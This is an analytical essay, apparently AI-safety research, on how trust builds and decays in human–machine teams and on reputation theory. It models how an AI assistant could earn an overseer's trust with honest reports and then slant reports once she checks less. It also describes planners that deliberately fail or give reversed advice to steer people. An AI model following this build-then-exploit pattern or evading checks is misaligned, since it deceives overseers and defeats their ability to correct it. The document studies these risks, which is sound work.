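The cushion may be smaller than the Beta model predicts, because the model gives a success from the first day as much weight as one from this morning. An overseer who knew that assistants can change would give older reports less weight. Suppose the totals of successes and failures both shrink by 5% before each new result is added. A perfect record then counts as at most 20 successes, so once it nears that limit, a longer record gives the assistant almost no further protection. One failure would lower trust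 from nearly 1 to about 0.90, or to about 0.82 if the totals shrink by 10% instead.

### From trust to reliance

The usual way to model how trust leads to reliance is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on which the probability of relying on the machine rises from near 0 to near 1 as its argument increases. Chen and colleagues use one sigmoid to turn trust into a belief, b, that the robot will succeed with a particular object. A second turns that belief and the stakes into the probability that the person lets the robot try:

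probability of letting it try = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the task, the robot earned 3 points for moving a wine glass safely and lost 9 points for breaking it. Moving a plastic bottle safely earned 1 point, and there was no penalty for dropping it. If the person's belief in success rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula predicts that the probability of letting the robot take the glass rises from 5% to 86%. For the bottle, it rises only from 62% to 71%.

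Trust therefore matters most when an error would be serious. If overseers behave the same way, a record built on routine reports would have its largest effect on the rare report with serious consequences, which a less trusting overseer would have checked.

The evidence that including trust improved the model's predictions is modest. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one in which people's belief in the robot never changed. The version with trust fitted the data only slightly better, with a log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) of −153.4 against −156.4, and it had more adjustable coefficients.

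For some people, the curve is so steep that it is nearly a threshold. The coefficients for Xu's example participant imply that the person almost always intervenes when trust is steady at 0.80 and almost never does at 0.87. Separately, a sudden drop in trust of just 0.004 within three seconds makes an intervention nearly certain, even from complete trust. A machine that let such a person's trust decline slowly enough could avoid triggering an intervention for a while, but trust would eventually fall to the level at which the person intervenes anyway.

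Mangalindan and colleagues found a similar relationship. They estimated each person's trust from when they intervened, without using the trust ratings. For most participants, low trust made intervention more likely, especially with hard objects, and the estimates followed the ratings people gave.

A model of trust in a machine's advice must also specify what a person does after rejecting it. Guo and colleagues compare two models of how a person responds when a robot advises them whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. In both, the person is more likely to follow the advice when they trust the robot more. Under the disuse model, a person who rejects the advice relies on their own judgment. Under the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends, so a planning robot could manipulate them. The paper compares the models in simulations and doesn't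 measure which behaviour is more common. For written reports, disuse seems the more natural assumption, since an overseer who doubts a report can check the source documents.

### What a long record is worth to the assistant

Checking plays the same part for reports as intervention does for robots. Suppose, as a simple rule, that the overseer accepts a report unchecked with a probability equal to her trust, so that her check rate is 1 minus her trust. Under the scoring used earlier, the assistant gains from slanting whenever she checks less than about 43% of reports, which means whenever her trust is above about 0.57.

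For both records in the table, we assume for now that reports the overseer doesn't check have no effect on her trust. Honesty becomes the assistant's better strategy again once her trust falls below 0.57. After 4 successes, her trust is 0.75 and she checks a quarter of the reports. One caught report lowers her trust to 0.60 and a second lowers it to 0.50, and the assistant can expect to slant between six and seven reports by then. After 36 successes, she checks only one report in 20 at first, and it takes 14 caught reports to bring her trust below 0.57. The assistant can expect to slant about 76 reports in that time.

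The extra 32 honest reports thus let the assistant submit roughly 70 more slanted ones, because each catch lowers her trust less and the catches are further apart. If she also counted every unchecked report as a success, the assistant would typically be able to submit hundreds of slanted reports, since most of them would raise her trust.

In the model, the overseer catches the assistant slanting 13 times and still checks fewer than 43% of its reports, which is hard to believe of a real overseer. This happens because the model treats every slanted report as an ordinary error by a machine that has mostly worked well. If the overseer recognizes even one of them as deliberate, she may dismiss the assistant or check everything from then on. How much the assistant can exploit her trust therefore depends heavily on whether its slanted reports could pass for mistakes.

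### Complacency and automation bias

A good record can also make a person less watchful without their deciding to check less. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators of the simulated plant monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Reduced attention becomes a problem when it falls further than the machine's reliability justifies.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on how people monitor automated systems and use their advice. They use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of an automated system, which appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. They may then miss a problem the machine didn't mention, or follow a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found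 both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

A well-known 1993 experiment on complacency by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges for faults, some of which it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants with the constant system detected about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the changing system. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults efficiently with either system.

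Constant performance made people less watchful, even when the automation was constantly mediocre. An assistant that writes every report in the same dependable way may likewise make a busy overseer less watchful, regardless of how much she says she trusts it.

Complacency can also lower the chance of detection without changing the check rate. If the overseer still checks 60% of reports but reads them so quickly that she finds only 60% of the slanted ones she checks, the assistant's chance of being caught is 36%, below the 43% needed to deter slanting. An analyst who counted only how often she opened the source documents would wrongly conclude that her checks were still a deterrent.

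### People who lose trust quickly or never gain it

Other experiments suggest that trust in machines can be too fragile for a patient deceiver to rely on. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

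In the Beta model's terms, these people gave failures much more weight than successes. If the overseer did the same, she might end the arrangement after catching one slanted report. The expected number of slanted reports would then fall from 76 to about 20, the number the assistant could write before she first caught one.

However, this aversion is a response to errors that people can see. An honest assistant could lose the overseer's trust through an occasional visible mistake, while one that hid its mistakes would keep it. The aversion therefore protects her only if her checks find the slanted reports. People in the experiments could also always choose the human forecast instead, whereas an overseer who has nobody else to write the reports may keep using an assistant that has disappointed her.

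People also differ widely in how their trust changes. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed as the researchers' model predicted; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down in ways the model didn't predict; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. An assistant that patiently tried to win a disbeliever's trust would gain nothing by it.

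Xu likewise found that trust ratings depended strongly on who the person was and how often they intervened, and only weakly on how often the robot failed. He also built a model to predict how a single event would change the trust of people it had no data on. He expected 95% of its errors to be no larger than 0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1. An assistant would need a lot of experience with a particular overseer before it could judge when slanting had become safe.

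### When trust and behaviour come apart

Xu's participants went through the same two flight scenarios twice. Their trust ratings differed noticeably the second time, but they intervened about as often as before. If the overseer's trust changed without affecting how often she checked, the assistant's incentives would stay the same.

Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects how much they use automation. A person who distrusts a machine may still leave it running if they doubt they could do the job better. Lee found that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

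If an assistant's reports are too technical for an overseer to judge, she could distrust the assistant and still accept most of its work, because checking it would tell her little. Low trust would then give her no protection. To find out whether the assistant has begun to benefit from slanting its reports, an analyst should plant known errors in a sample of them and measure how many the overseer catches.

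## What planning algorithms do when they model a human's trust

Several robotics groups have given planners an equation for how a person's trust changes with a robot's record. Planners are programs that search for the course of action with the highest expected reward. Most of these researchers wanted robots that cooperate better with people, so they usually scored the robot on results the person also wanted, and they seldom included trust in the score. The planners still built trust and used it, and in some simulations they gave people false evidence to change their trust.

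### Why a planner comes to value trust

A Markov decision process describes a problem to a planner as a set of states, the actions available in each, their rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The planner works out what each state is worth with this rule:

value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of (reward now + γ × expected value of the next state)

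Here γ is the discount factor. If the state describes only the task, the planner does not favor actions for their effect on the person. If the state also includes her trust, and the robot can get more reward when she trusts it, the rule assigns extra value to actions that raise trust. Suppose that high trust is worth 10 points more than low trust from the next step onward, and that γ is 0.9. The planner will then give up as much as 9 points now to move her from low trust to high. It has an instrumental control incentive on her trust, even though its goal does not include trust.

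### Bottles first, wine glass last

Because trust is hidden from the robot, Chen and colleagues gave their table-clearing robot a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden. The planner acts on its belief, which assigns a probability to each value the hidden part might have. In their trust-POMDP, the visible part of the state is the set of objects still on the table, and the hidden part is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Each round has four steps:

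1. The planner chooses an object, given what is left on the table and its current belief about trust, and the robot reaches for it.
2. The person either lets the robot continue or takes the object herself.
3. The planner revises its belief using her response. If she let the robot take something fragile, higher levels of trust become more probable.
4. The planner adjusts its belief again for the effect of the outcome, upward after a success and downward after a failure.

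Letting the robot move an object is stronger evidence of trust for some objects than for others. Suppose the planner initially assigns equal probability to the person giving the robot a 90% or a 50% chance of success with any object. Under the formula that Chen and colleagues use for people's choices, if she lets the robot take the wine glass, the probability that she is the more confident type rises to about 95%. Letting it take a can of fish, which would make a mess if dropped, raises that probability to 75%, and a plastic bottle only to 53%. But she will probably let the robot move the bottle, and each success raises her trust.

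The resulting policy moved the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a myopic policy that ignored changes in trust and reached for the glass first because it was worth the most points. They tested both on 201 people online, who watched videos of the robot, and on 20 people working beside a real one. With the trust-POMDP, people took over the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. They took over the can 54% less often online and never in person. Teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

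Average trust did not differ significantly between the two policies, so the planner's advantage came mainly from when it used that trust. The robot did routine work while people were wary and left the risky object, a glass, until they were less likely to step in. An assistant that meant to deceive its overseer would follow the same schedule. The schedule was harmless here because the robot always succeeded with the glass.

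Mangalindan and colleagues found a similar advantage for their grocery robot, which could ask its supervisor for help. A policy that accounted for the supervisor's trust outperformed the best policy that did not.

### False evidence in a shared cause

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. The team now did best if the person took the glass herself, so too much trust was a problem. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose with any object and reduced the reward for moving a bottle.

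The planner had the robot start with the can to test the simulated person's trust. If she stopped the robot, her trust was already low and the robot didn't need to reduce it. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower her trust, so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged a score of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust. The researchers didn't try deliberate failure on real people.

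By failing with the bottles, the robot gave the person a more accurate idea of its ability with the glass but a false idea of its ability with bottles. A spoken warning about the glass would have avoided the false impression, but the robot could not speak. The planner had no rule against misleading her and no score for honesty, so it used failure, the only signal available.

Robots that can speak have more options. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied what a hospital robot should say after a failed delivery. They fitted a model with two levels of trust to data from 16 people, each of whom completed 60 trials. The model gives these probabilities for trust after a failure:

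| Robot's message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of fault | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A planner that used this model to keep people relying on the robot would deny fault to people who trusted it and give long explanations to people who didn't. Mangalindan and colleagues did not run such a planner, though they describe the model as groundwork for one. They advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but a planner would follow that advice only if its designers penalized false denials or removed them from its options. The exact ranking of the messages is uncertain, because the robot could have given each one only about 60 times across all participants.

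### Expected plans at low trust, cheap plans at high trust

*Trust-Aware Planning* (2023), by Zahedi and Sreedharan with Mudit Verma and Subbarao Kambhampati, describes a situation much closer to that of the overseer and her assistant. A supervisor gives a robot a series of tasks and decides whether to watch each one. The robot has an accurate model of the task, but hers is partly wrong. The robot can follow the plan she expects or a more efficient one that looks like a mistake to her. If she watches it follow the more efficient plan, she may stop it before it finishes.

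The states in this model are levels of trust. At level i, she watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. If the robot follows the expected plan, trust rises one level, or stays where it is if it is already at the top. If the robot follows an unexpected plan, the probabilities below the top level are:

trust rises one level: 1 − ω(i)

trust stays the same: ω(i) × P

trust falls one level: ω(i) × (1 − P)

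P is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the plan is closer to what she expected. Trust can't rise above the top level, so the chance of staying there is the sum of the first two probabilities. In the experiments, P was 0 for the efficient plan, so the robot lost a level of trust whenever she watched it follow that plan.

According to the first line, an unexpected plan raises the human's trust if she wasn't watching, because she learns only that the robot reached its goal. That is reasonable here, since the robot did reach it, but the same rule would also raise her trust after a slanted report if she didn't notice the slant.

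Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor, the numerical trust values and the order of the tasks in a simulated office. The most common policy was to follow the plan the human expected at the two lowest trust levels and a more efficient plan at the two highest. They also tried a Mars rover whose human supervisor doesn't know that it can carry several samples at once, so its efficient plans look impossible to her. There, the planner chose the expected plan at every trust level except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, building trust and then using it in this way had an expected value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for a rover that always followed the expected plan.

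### The study of 79 participants

Zahedi and Sreedharan then recruited 79 people, nearly all students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but lost 200 points if the robot failed to reach its goal. The robot used the common trust-aware policy with 24 participants, always followed the expected plan with 18, always followed the cheap plan with 17, and chose at random with 20.

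After the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the efficient plan. Trust rose significantly over the ten rounds only with the trust-aware robot and the one that always did what people expected.

The researchers left everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer out of these figures because those people had seen too little of the robot's behavior. The published statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 remained. The excluded people matter a great deal for judging how a robot might exploit trust, because a supervisor who hardly ever watches is the easiest to exploit.

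The evidence for a difference in cost is also weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives an average total cost of 155.97 (standard deviation 41.18) for the trust-aware robot and 3,170.20 (standard deviation 4,044.63) for the one that always followed the expected plan. It reports a t value of 9.63, where t measures the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. Calculating t from the printed averages and standard deviations instead gives a value between about 2.4 and 3.7, depending on the number of participants and the version of the test. This still favors the trust-aware robot, but much less decisively.

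Much of the difference probably comes from a single map. In the task the robot received at the highest level of trust, the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost plan 19. In the other three tasks, the two plans' costs differed by at most 9. A robot that always followed the expected plan therefore incurred the cost of 500 each time it had a participant's full trust.

Using data from the other three conditions, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that people watched 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at the four levels of trust. If these rates held indefinitely, the common policy would settle into a cycle. The supervisor would see the robot follow a low-effort plan in about 28% of all tasks, lose some trust each time, and then regain it. She would never recognize the pattern, because the model represents only her current level of trust. A real supervisor might notice that the robot behaves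 differently once she starts watching less often.

Zahedi and Sreedharan say that a robot can safely aim for complete trust only if its model of the task is correct. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a small chance that the robot fails while nobody is watching, with a large penalty for failure. The planner may then aim for less than complete trust. This protects the supervisor from a robot whose model of the task is wrong, but an assistant that benefits from slanted reports can have a correct model. The overseer would be safe only if the assistant's score also counted the harm she suffers.

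### Advice that the robot wants people to disobey

Guo and colleagues tested their disuse and reverse psychology models in a simulated mission where a robot scans 15 sites in turn and advises its human partner on whether to wear protective gear. Wearing gear at a safe site wastes time, and going without it at a dangerous one risks injury. The robot tracks her trust with the Beta model's two totals, and she follows its advice with a probability equal to that trust. When she doesn't follow it, she uses her own judgment in the disuse model and does the opposite of what the robot advised in the reverse psychology model.

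When the planner assumed she would do the opposite, it gave honest advice at high trust and reversed its advice once trust fell to about a half. Suppose her totals are 50 for good experience and 100 for bad, so her trust is 0.33, and the robot is confident a site is safe. She will leave the gear behind a third of the time if the robot advises her to, but two thirds of the time if it advises her to wear it. If it advises her to wear it and the site turns out to be safe, the bad advice counts as a failure and her trust falls to 0.29, which makes her even more likely to do the opposite of what the robot says.

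In this model, a robot that the human thoroughly distrusts is as useful as one she thoroughly trusts, because in either case the robot can predict what she will do. Each failure also counts twice as much as a success, so low trust is quicker to reach than high trust. The planner therefore began driving trust down even when it was slightly above a half.

The manipulation disappeared when the planner assumed that the human would ignore advice she didn't trust. Her information was less accurate than the robot's, so the team did better when she followed its advice. This result depended on the robot treating its own information as more accurate than hers. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat her information as correct instead, it favored lower trust.

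They also simulated missions in which the planner's assumption was right or wrong, and added a bonus for gaining trust. The table gives average results for an accurate robot whose partner starts with a trust of 0.33. The scores are losses, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Planner's assumption and reward | Score if she does the opposite | Score if she uses her own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
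| She does the opposite; task reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| She does the opposite; trust bonus added | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| She uses her own judgment; task reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation would be the team's best strategy if people really did the opposite of what they were advised. Otherwise it would harm them, and the planner can't discover this because it never revises its assumption about how people behave.

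### A reward for gaining trust

The bonus, which Guo and colleagues call a trust-seeking reward, pays the robot whenever its advice matches the facts and so raises trust. At site k it is worth:

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus was about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the fifteenth. When several sites remained, it made the planner give honest advice in most states, even when trust was slightly below a half. At the last site, the planner went back to manipulation.

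Suppose her trust is 0.4 and the last site is safe. The team loses 50 points if she wears gear and 6 if she does not. On average, it loses 32.4 points if the robot advises her honestly and 23.6 if the robot reverses its advice. The robot therefore gains 8.8 points by misleading her and gives up a bonus of 0.04. At the first site, the same deception would have lost it a bonus of 30 points and any later benefit from her trust. The bonus delays the manipulation but does not prevent it.

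In a 2023 follow-up paper, Guo and colleagues designed a bonus with a guaranteed limit on how much it could harm the team's performance. They assign each state of trust a number called its potential. The bonus for a step is the discount factor γ times the potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one. Over a mission, the discounted bonuses cancel except at the start and the finish, so the total depends only on where trust began and ended. This lets the designers cap the performance loss at an amount they choose. With a cap of zero, the robot manipulated its partner as before, but with a cap of 300 points it gave honest advice in most states.

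A large bonus had the side effect of making the planner value a low-trust start more than a high-trust one. Guo and colleagues suggest this happened because a distrustful partner offered more opportunities to earn the bonus.

Both kinds of bonus reward the robot for being trusted, whether or not it deserves the trust. This does little harm in the simulations because the partner finds out after every site whether the advice was right. An overseer who checks few reports doesn't get this feedback on most of them, so a bonus for gaining her trust would reward the assistant for a slanted report that goes unnoticed as readily as for an honest one.

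### When the robot wants something different

In most of these experiments, the robot and the person shared a goal. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) let the robot's goal differ from the person's and assumed that the person didn't know the robot's goal. In their model, a trusting person tries to infer that goal from the robot's actions but never suspects that the robot chose those actions to influence her.

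In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. In each round, only one of them can carry plates, up to a maximum of two. Each scores a point for every plate on the table at the end, minus an effort cost for the plates they carried themselves. If the person knew how little effort the robot needed, the robot would carry all four plates, scoring 2.4 to her 4. But she doesn't know, and the robot brings only one plate in the first round. If she trusts the robot, she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates herself in the second round. The robot then scores 2.8 and she scores 2.

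A fully rational person who was already fairly sure that the robot found carrying easy would not be fooled, so the robot would have to carry all four plates. But even a fully rational person carried the extra plates when she started with very little idea of how much effort carrying took the robot. A suspicious overseer may likewise be misled if she knows too little about the assistant's goals.

This kind of influence doesn't always hurt the person. In another simulation, a robot briefly pulled a table away from its destination to get its partner to take over, and both did better on their objectives than under the other strategies tested. Losey and Sadigh also asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it on purpose. The volunteers did more of the work than with a robot that always helped, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They wrongly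 concluded that the robot's goal wasn't to keep it upright, yet felt they understood this robot about as well as the helpful one. The robot followed a simple rule in this experiment, so the results show how people respond to such behavior, not that a planner would discover it.

The more recent *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) considers repeated encounters and criticizes earlier planners for treating each one in isolation. In its example, other drivers learn over time that they can refuse to let in a self-driving car that always gives way when it tries to change lanes. BAIT's controller therefore tracks each driver's slowly changing belief about how readily the car gives way, and a single setting balances influencing that belief against keeping the driver's trust. Mun and colleagues report that people trusted this controller more than ones that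 kept their influence by being unpredictable, and that it performed the task about as well. However, "trust" in the controller's objective mainly means that the car behaves predictably, and a patient deceiver can be very predictable until it changes its behavior.

### What this implies about a deceptive planner

A planner treats rewards as numbers, so it would use the same method if its goal were harmful. We can see what it would do by putting the overseer and her assistant into Zahedi and Sreedharan's model. She has four levels of trust and, from lowest to highest, checks 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of reports, the rates at which participants watched the robot. An honest report replaces the expected plan, and a slanted report replaces the easier one. As before, honesty earns 1 point, while slanting earns 4 points if she doesn't check and loses 3 if she does.

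A patient assistant does best by being honest at the three lower trust levels and slanting every report at the highest. This policy has the same form as the rover's. In the long run, the assistant earns about 2.1 points per report, compared with 1 for constant honesty. It would still earn about 1.8 if each slanted report she caught reset trust to the lowest level.

These planners are therefore good evidence that building trust and then exploiting it can be the ordinary solution to a planning problem. An AI could find this strategy without any special talent for scheming if it looked far enough ahead, understood how its overseer's trust worked and stood to gain from deceiving her. Its early behavior would also look like that of a helpful robot. Researchers can tell the two kinds of robot apart in these experiments because they wrote the reward functions.

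The experiments are much weaker evidence that a real AI system would behave this way. The researchers gave the planners a model of trust, a planning horizon and a small set of actions, while a language model would have to acquire something equivalent through training. The problems were also tiny, with four levels of trust or five objects on a table. The people in the models were easier to exploit than a real overseer might be. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect deliberate deception, and Zahedi and Sreedharan's supervisor loses only one level of trust however often the robot surprises her. She would also have little to complain about if she later learned what the robot had done unwatched, because it had completed her tasks, whereas a slanted report's source documents can expose it months later.

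The conclusion also depends on what the overseer does when she catches the assistant. Suppose she dismissed it permanently after the first slanted report she caught, and its discount factor was 0.99. At the highest level of trust, slanting every report until she caught it would be worth about 10 points in total, while always reporting honestly would be worth 100.

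## When a good reputation is worth keeping and when it pays to betray it

Since the early 1980s, economists have used models to work out how threats like dismissal affect firms, advisers and others whose earnings depend on their record. The overseer in these models knows that the other party may be building trust in order to abuse it, unlike the person the robotics planners dealt with, who followed a fixed equation.

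### The condition for staying honest

Suppose honest work earns the assistant v points per report. One deception earns it G points, which it keeps even if caught. The overseer catches the deception with probability q, and the assistant then earns only w points for each later report. Its discount factor is d.

By deceiving her once, the assistant gains G − v points immediately. With probability q, it then loses v − w points on every later report, and those losses have a present value of d × (v − w) / (1 − d). Honesty is therefore at least as good as deception when:

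G − v ≤ q × d × (v − w) / (1 − d)

Take v = 1, w = 0 and d = 0.9. If the overseer discovers half of all deceptions, the right-hand side is 4.5, so the assistant gains by deceiving only if the deception earns more than 5.5 points. If she discovers one in ten, the right-hand side is 0.9 and the threshold falls to 1.9 points. As long as the numbers stay fixed, the same condition covers longer schemes, because the assistant faces the same choice at every report. For example, slanting every report until she catches one breaks even at the same values of G.

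Honest reports can lead an overseer to check less often, which makes deception more attractive. If a deception gains the assistant 3 points, honesty is the better strategy only while the overseer discovers at least 22% of deceptions. She is safe if she carefully checks half the reports. If a run of accurate reports persuades her to check only one in ten, discovery becomes too unlikely for the penalty to keep the assistant honest.

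Trust can also strengthen the penalty by giving an honest assistant more to lose, such as better work or fewer delays. The penalty depends on q(v − w), so if her chance of discovering a deception falls from 50% to 10%, the assistant must have five times as much to lose per report to keep the penalty the same. Giving the assistant more responsible work may not be enough, since that usually makes deception more profitable too.

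### An adviser who may be a friend or an enemy

The honesty condition leaves out what the overseer believes about the assistant's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) makes such beliefs central by modeling a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can make the same promises as a friend, so advisers can gain credibility only through what they do, for instance by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore tells the truth to be believed, and lies when the stakes are high enough that the lie gains more than the lost credibility is worth. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) apply the idea to politics, where they expect some partnerships to last only until one side exploits its reputation.

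Whether an enemy adviser gains by waiting to lie depends on the stakes. In a small example, the adviser will give five reports, four on matters worth 1 point each and a final one on a matter worth 10. It loses the points at stake when the overseer believes a true report and gains them when she believes a false one. She always discovers a lie afterwards and never believes that adviser again. Without discounting, an adviser that lies immediately gains 1 point, while one that tells the truth four times and then lies gains 10 − 4 = 6 points. If the last matter were also worth 1 point, waiting would leave the adviser with −3 points, so it would lie immediately.

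This assumes that she believes every report until she discovers a lie. Suppose instead that she initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the adviser is a friend, and that she acts on a report only if it is at least 50% likely to be true. If enemies always told the truth about small matters, a clean record would leave her estimate at 40%, and she would ignore the important report. If enemies lied about a small matter one time in three, a clean record would raise her estimate to:

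0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5

A clean record persuades a rational overseer only to the extent that some enemies would already have spoiled theirs.

The pattern can occur even when the target knows it faces an adversary. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy whose target knows the spy is hostile, but not whether the spy has secret information. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target becomes less careful. An AI could similarly gain by hiding what it can do, even from an overseer who doubts its motives.

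### How a small doubt can support a long good record

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that even a small chance of a friend is enough to make reputation matter. It starts from a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces a possible rival in one town after another. In each town, the store earns *a* points (where *a* is greater than 1) if the rival stays out, earns nothing if it lets the rival in peacefully, and loses 1 point if it fights a price war. The puzzle is that the store never fights, even though it seems it should fight early rivals to scare off later ones. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the store will give in and the rival will enter. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that, so the store gives in there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

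Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store can then imitate one that does, but a single surrender would permanently reveal that it is ordinary. A rival gains b points, between 0 and 1, by entering peacefully and loses 1 − b if the store fights. With n towns left, rivals stay out if the probability that the store enjoys fighting is above b^n. When b is one half and ten towns are left, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep them out. The ordinary store therefore avoids almost every challenge, however long the series is, and gives in only near the end.

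Similar arithmetic applies when an overseer relies on an assistant's reports. Suppose she relies on the next report only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be honest, and always learns afterwards whether it was. The assistant is either committed to honesty or an opportunist that is honest only when that benefits it. For the last report, she needs to be 50% sure that it is committed. With two reports left, 25% is enough, because an opportunist will be honest some of the time to keep her trust for the last one. The required probability halves with each additional report and falls below one in a thousand with ten left. With more than ten left, the opportunist is always honest.

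This is the build-then-exploit pattern, and it arises even though the overseer fully understands it. It is reasonable for her to rely on an opportunist during its honest phase, because its reports are accurate then. Her risk is concentrated in the last few reports.

The pattern also requires the store to be somewhat patient. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary store gives in at the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1 / (a + 1). The honesty condition gives the same threshold when discovery is certain, since the store loses 1 point now by fighting and protects at most a points in each later town. When a is 2, the store will fight only if its discount factor is at least a third.

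Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that the store's reputation can survive even if every rival knows the store is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure the others know. An assistant with several overseers might benefit in the same way. Each overseer may have caught it slanting a report, yet still rely on it because she expects it to keep acting trustworthy in front of the others.

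### What patience guarantees, and to whom

Kreps and Wilson analyse one game in detail. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove a more general result about one long-lived player facing a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, at the same time as the long-lived player, after seeing everything that happened in earlier rounds. If the opponents think it possible that the long-lived player will always take the fixed action to which it would most like to commit itself, then a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as if it could make that commitment. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

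Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain the result with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm's payoffs are:

| Firm's effort | Customized product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 3 | 1 |

Customers buy the customized product only if they think high effort is at least 50% likely. If the firm always makes a high effort, it surprises every customer who expected low effort. Each surprise at least doubles the probability, in later customers' eyes, that the firm is committed to high effort. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, nine doublings take it above 50%, so the firm makes at most nine sales to customers who expect low effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, the firm is guaranteed to average at least 1.83 points per sale, close to the 2 it would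 earn if customers trusted it from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed average is less than 0.8, which is worse than making a low effort every time.

The theorem guarantees the firm's earnings but not the quality of its work, so the firm will sometimes cut corners if doing so earns it more than 2 points on average. The guarantee also depends on later customers seeing how much effort the firm made for earlier customers who didn't trust it. Levine and Fudenberg say the result must be modified when the players don't move simultaneously, because observers may then be unable to tell two strategies apart. For example, an overseer who distrusts the assistant and writes the report herself never finds out whether the assistant would have been honest.

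### The argument that repetition keeps agents honest

The honesty condition also supports a much more reassuring view, in which repeated dealing is the cure for deception. As d approaches 1, the penalty for being caught grows without limit, as long as the overseer has some chance of discovering a deception and the loss is permanent. With v = 1 and w = 0, a deception must earn more than these amounts to tempt the assistant:

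| Discount factor | Half of deceptions discovered | One in ten discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 500.5 | 100.9 |

An assistant patient enough to build trust also has reason to keep it. On this view, the worry is a short-sighted assistant, because a patient one always has a long future to protect and so will behave well indefinitely. The argument doesn't require the assistant to have a hidden good character. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which two patient players cooperate in every round because the first betrayal would end cooperation for good. They also note that people trust an established jeweller more readily than a stranger selling watches on a subway platform.

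A reputation can also be for honesty in general. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a firm that privately learns its costs and then tells each customer what it intends to do. An honest firm keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunist may break it. Customers see the current promise and whether the firm has kept its earlier ones. A sufficiently patient firm of either kind can earn almost as much as if its promises were binding, provided that it nearly always knows what it will be able to deliver and that any of its actions may sometimes prove impossible. Such a firm can decline expensive work without losing its reputation.

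This argument is strong and probably describes many relationships well, but it treats good behaviour as the natural outcome of repetition, when repetition only makes it possible. Mailath and Samuelson note that without uncertainty about the firm's character, a patient firm could average anything from 1 to 2 points in equilibrium, and a long record of high effort would give customers no reason to expect high effort to continue. The argument also assumes that punishment is permanent.

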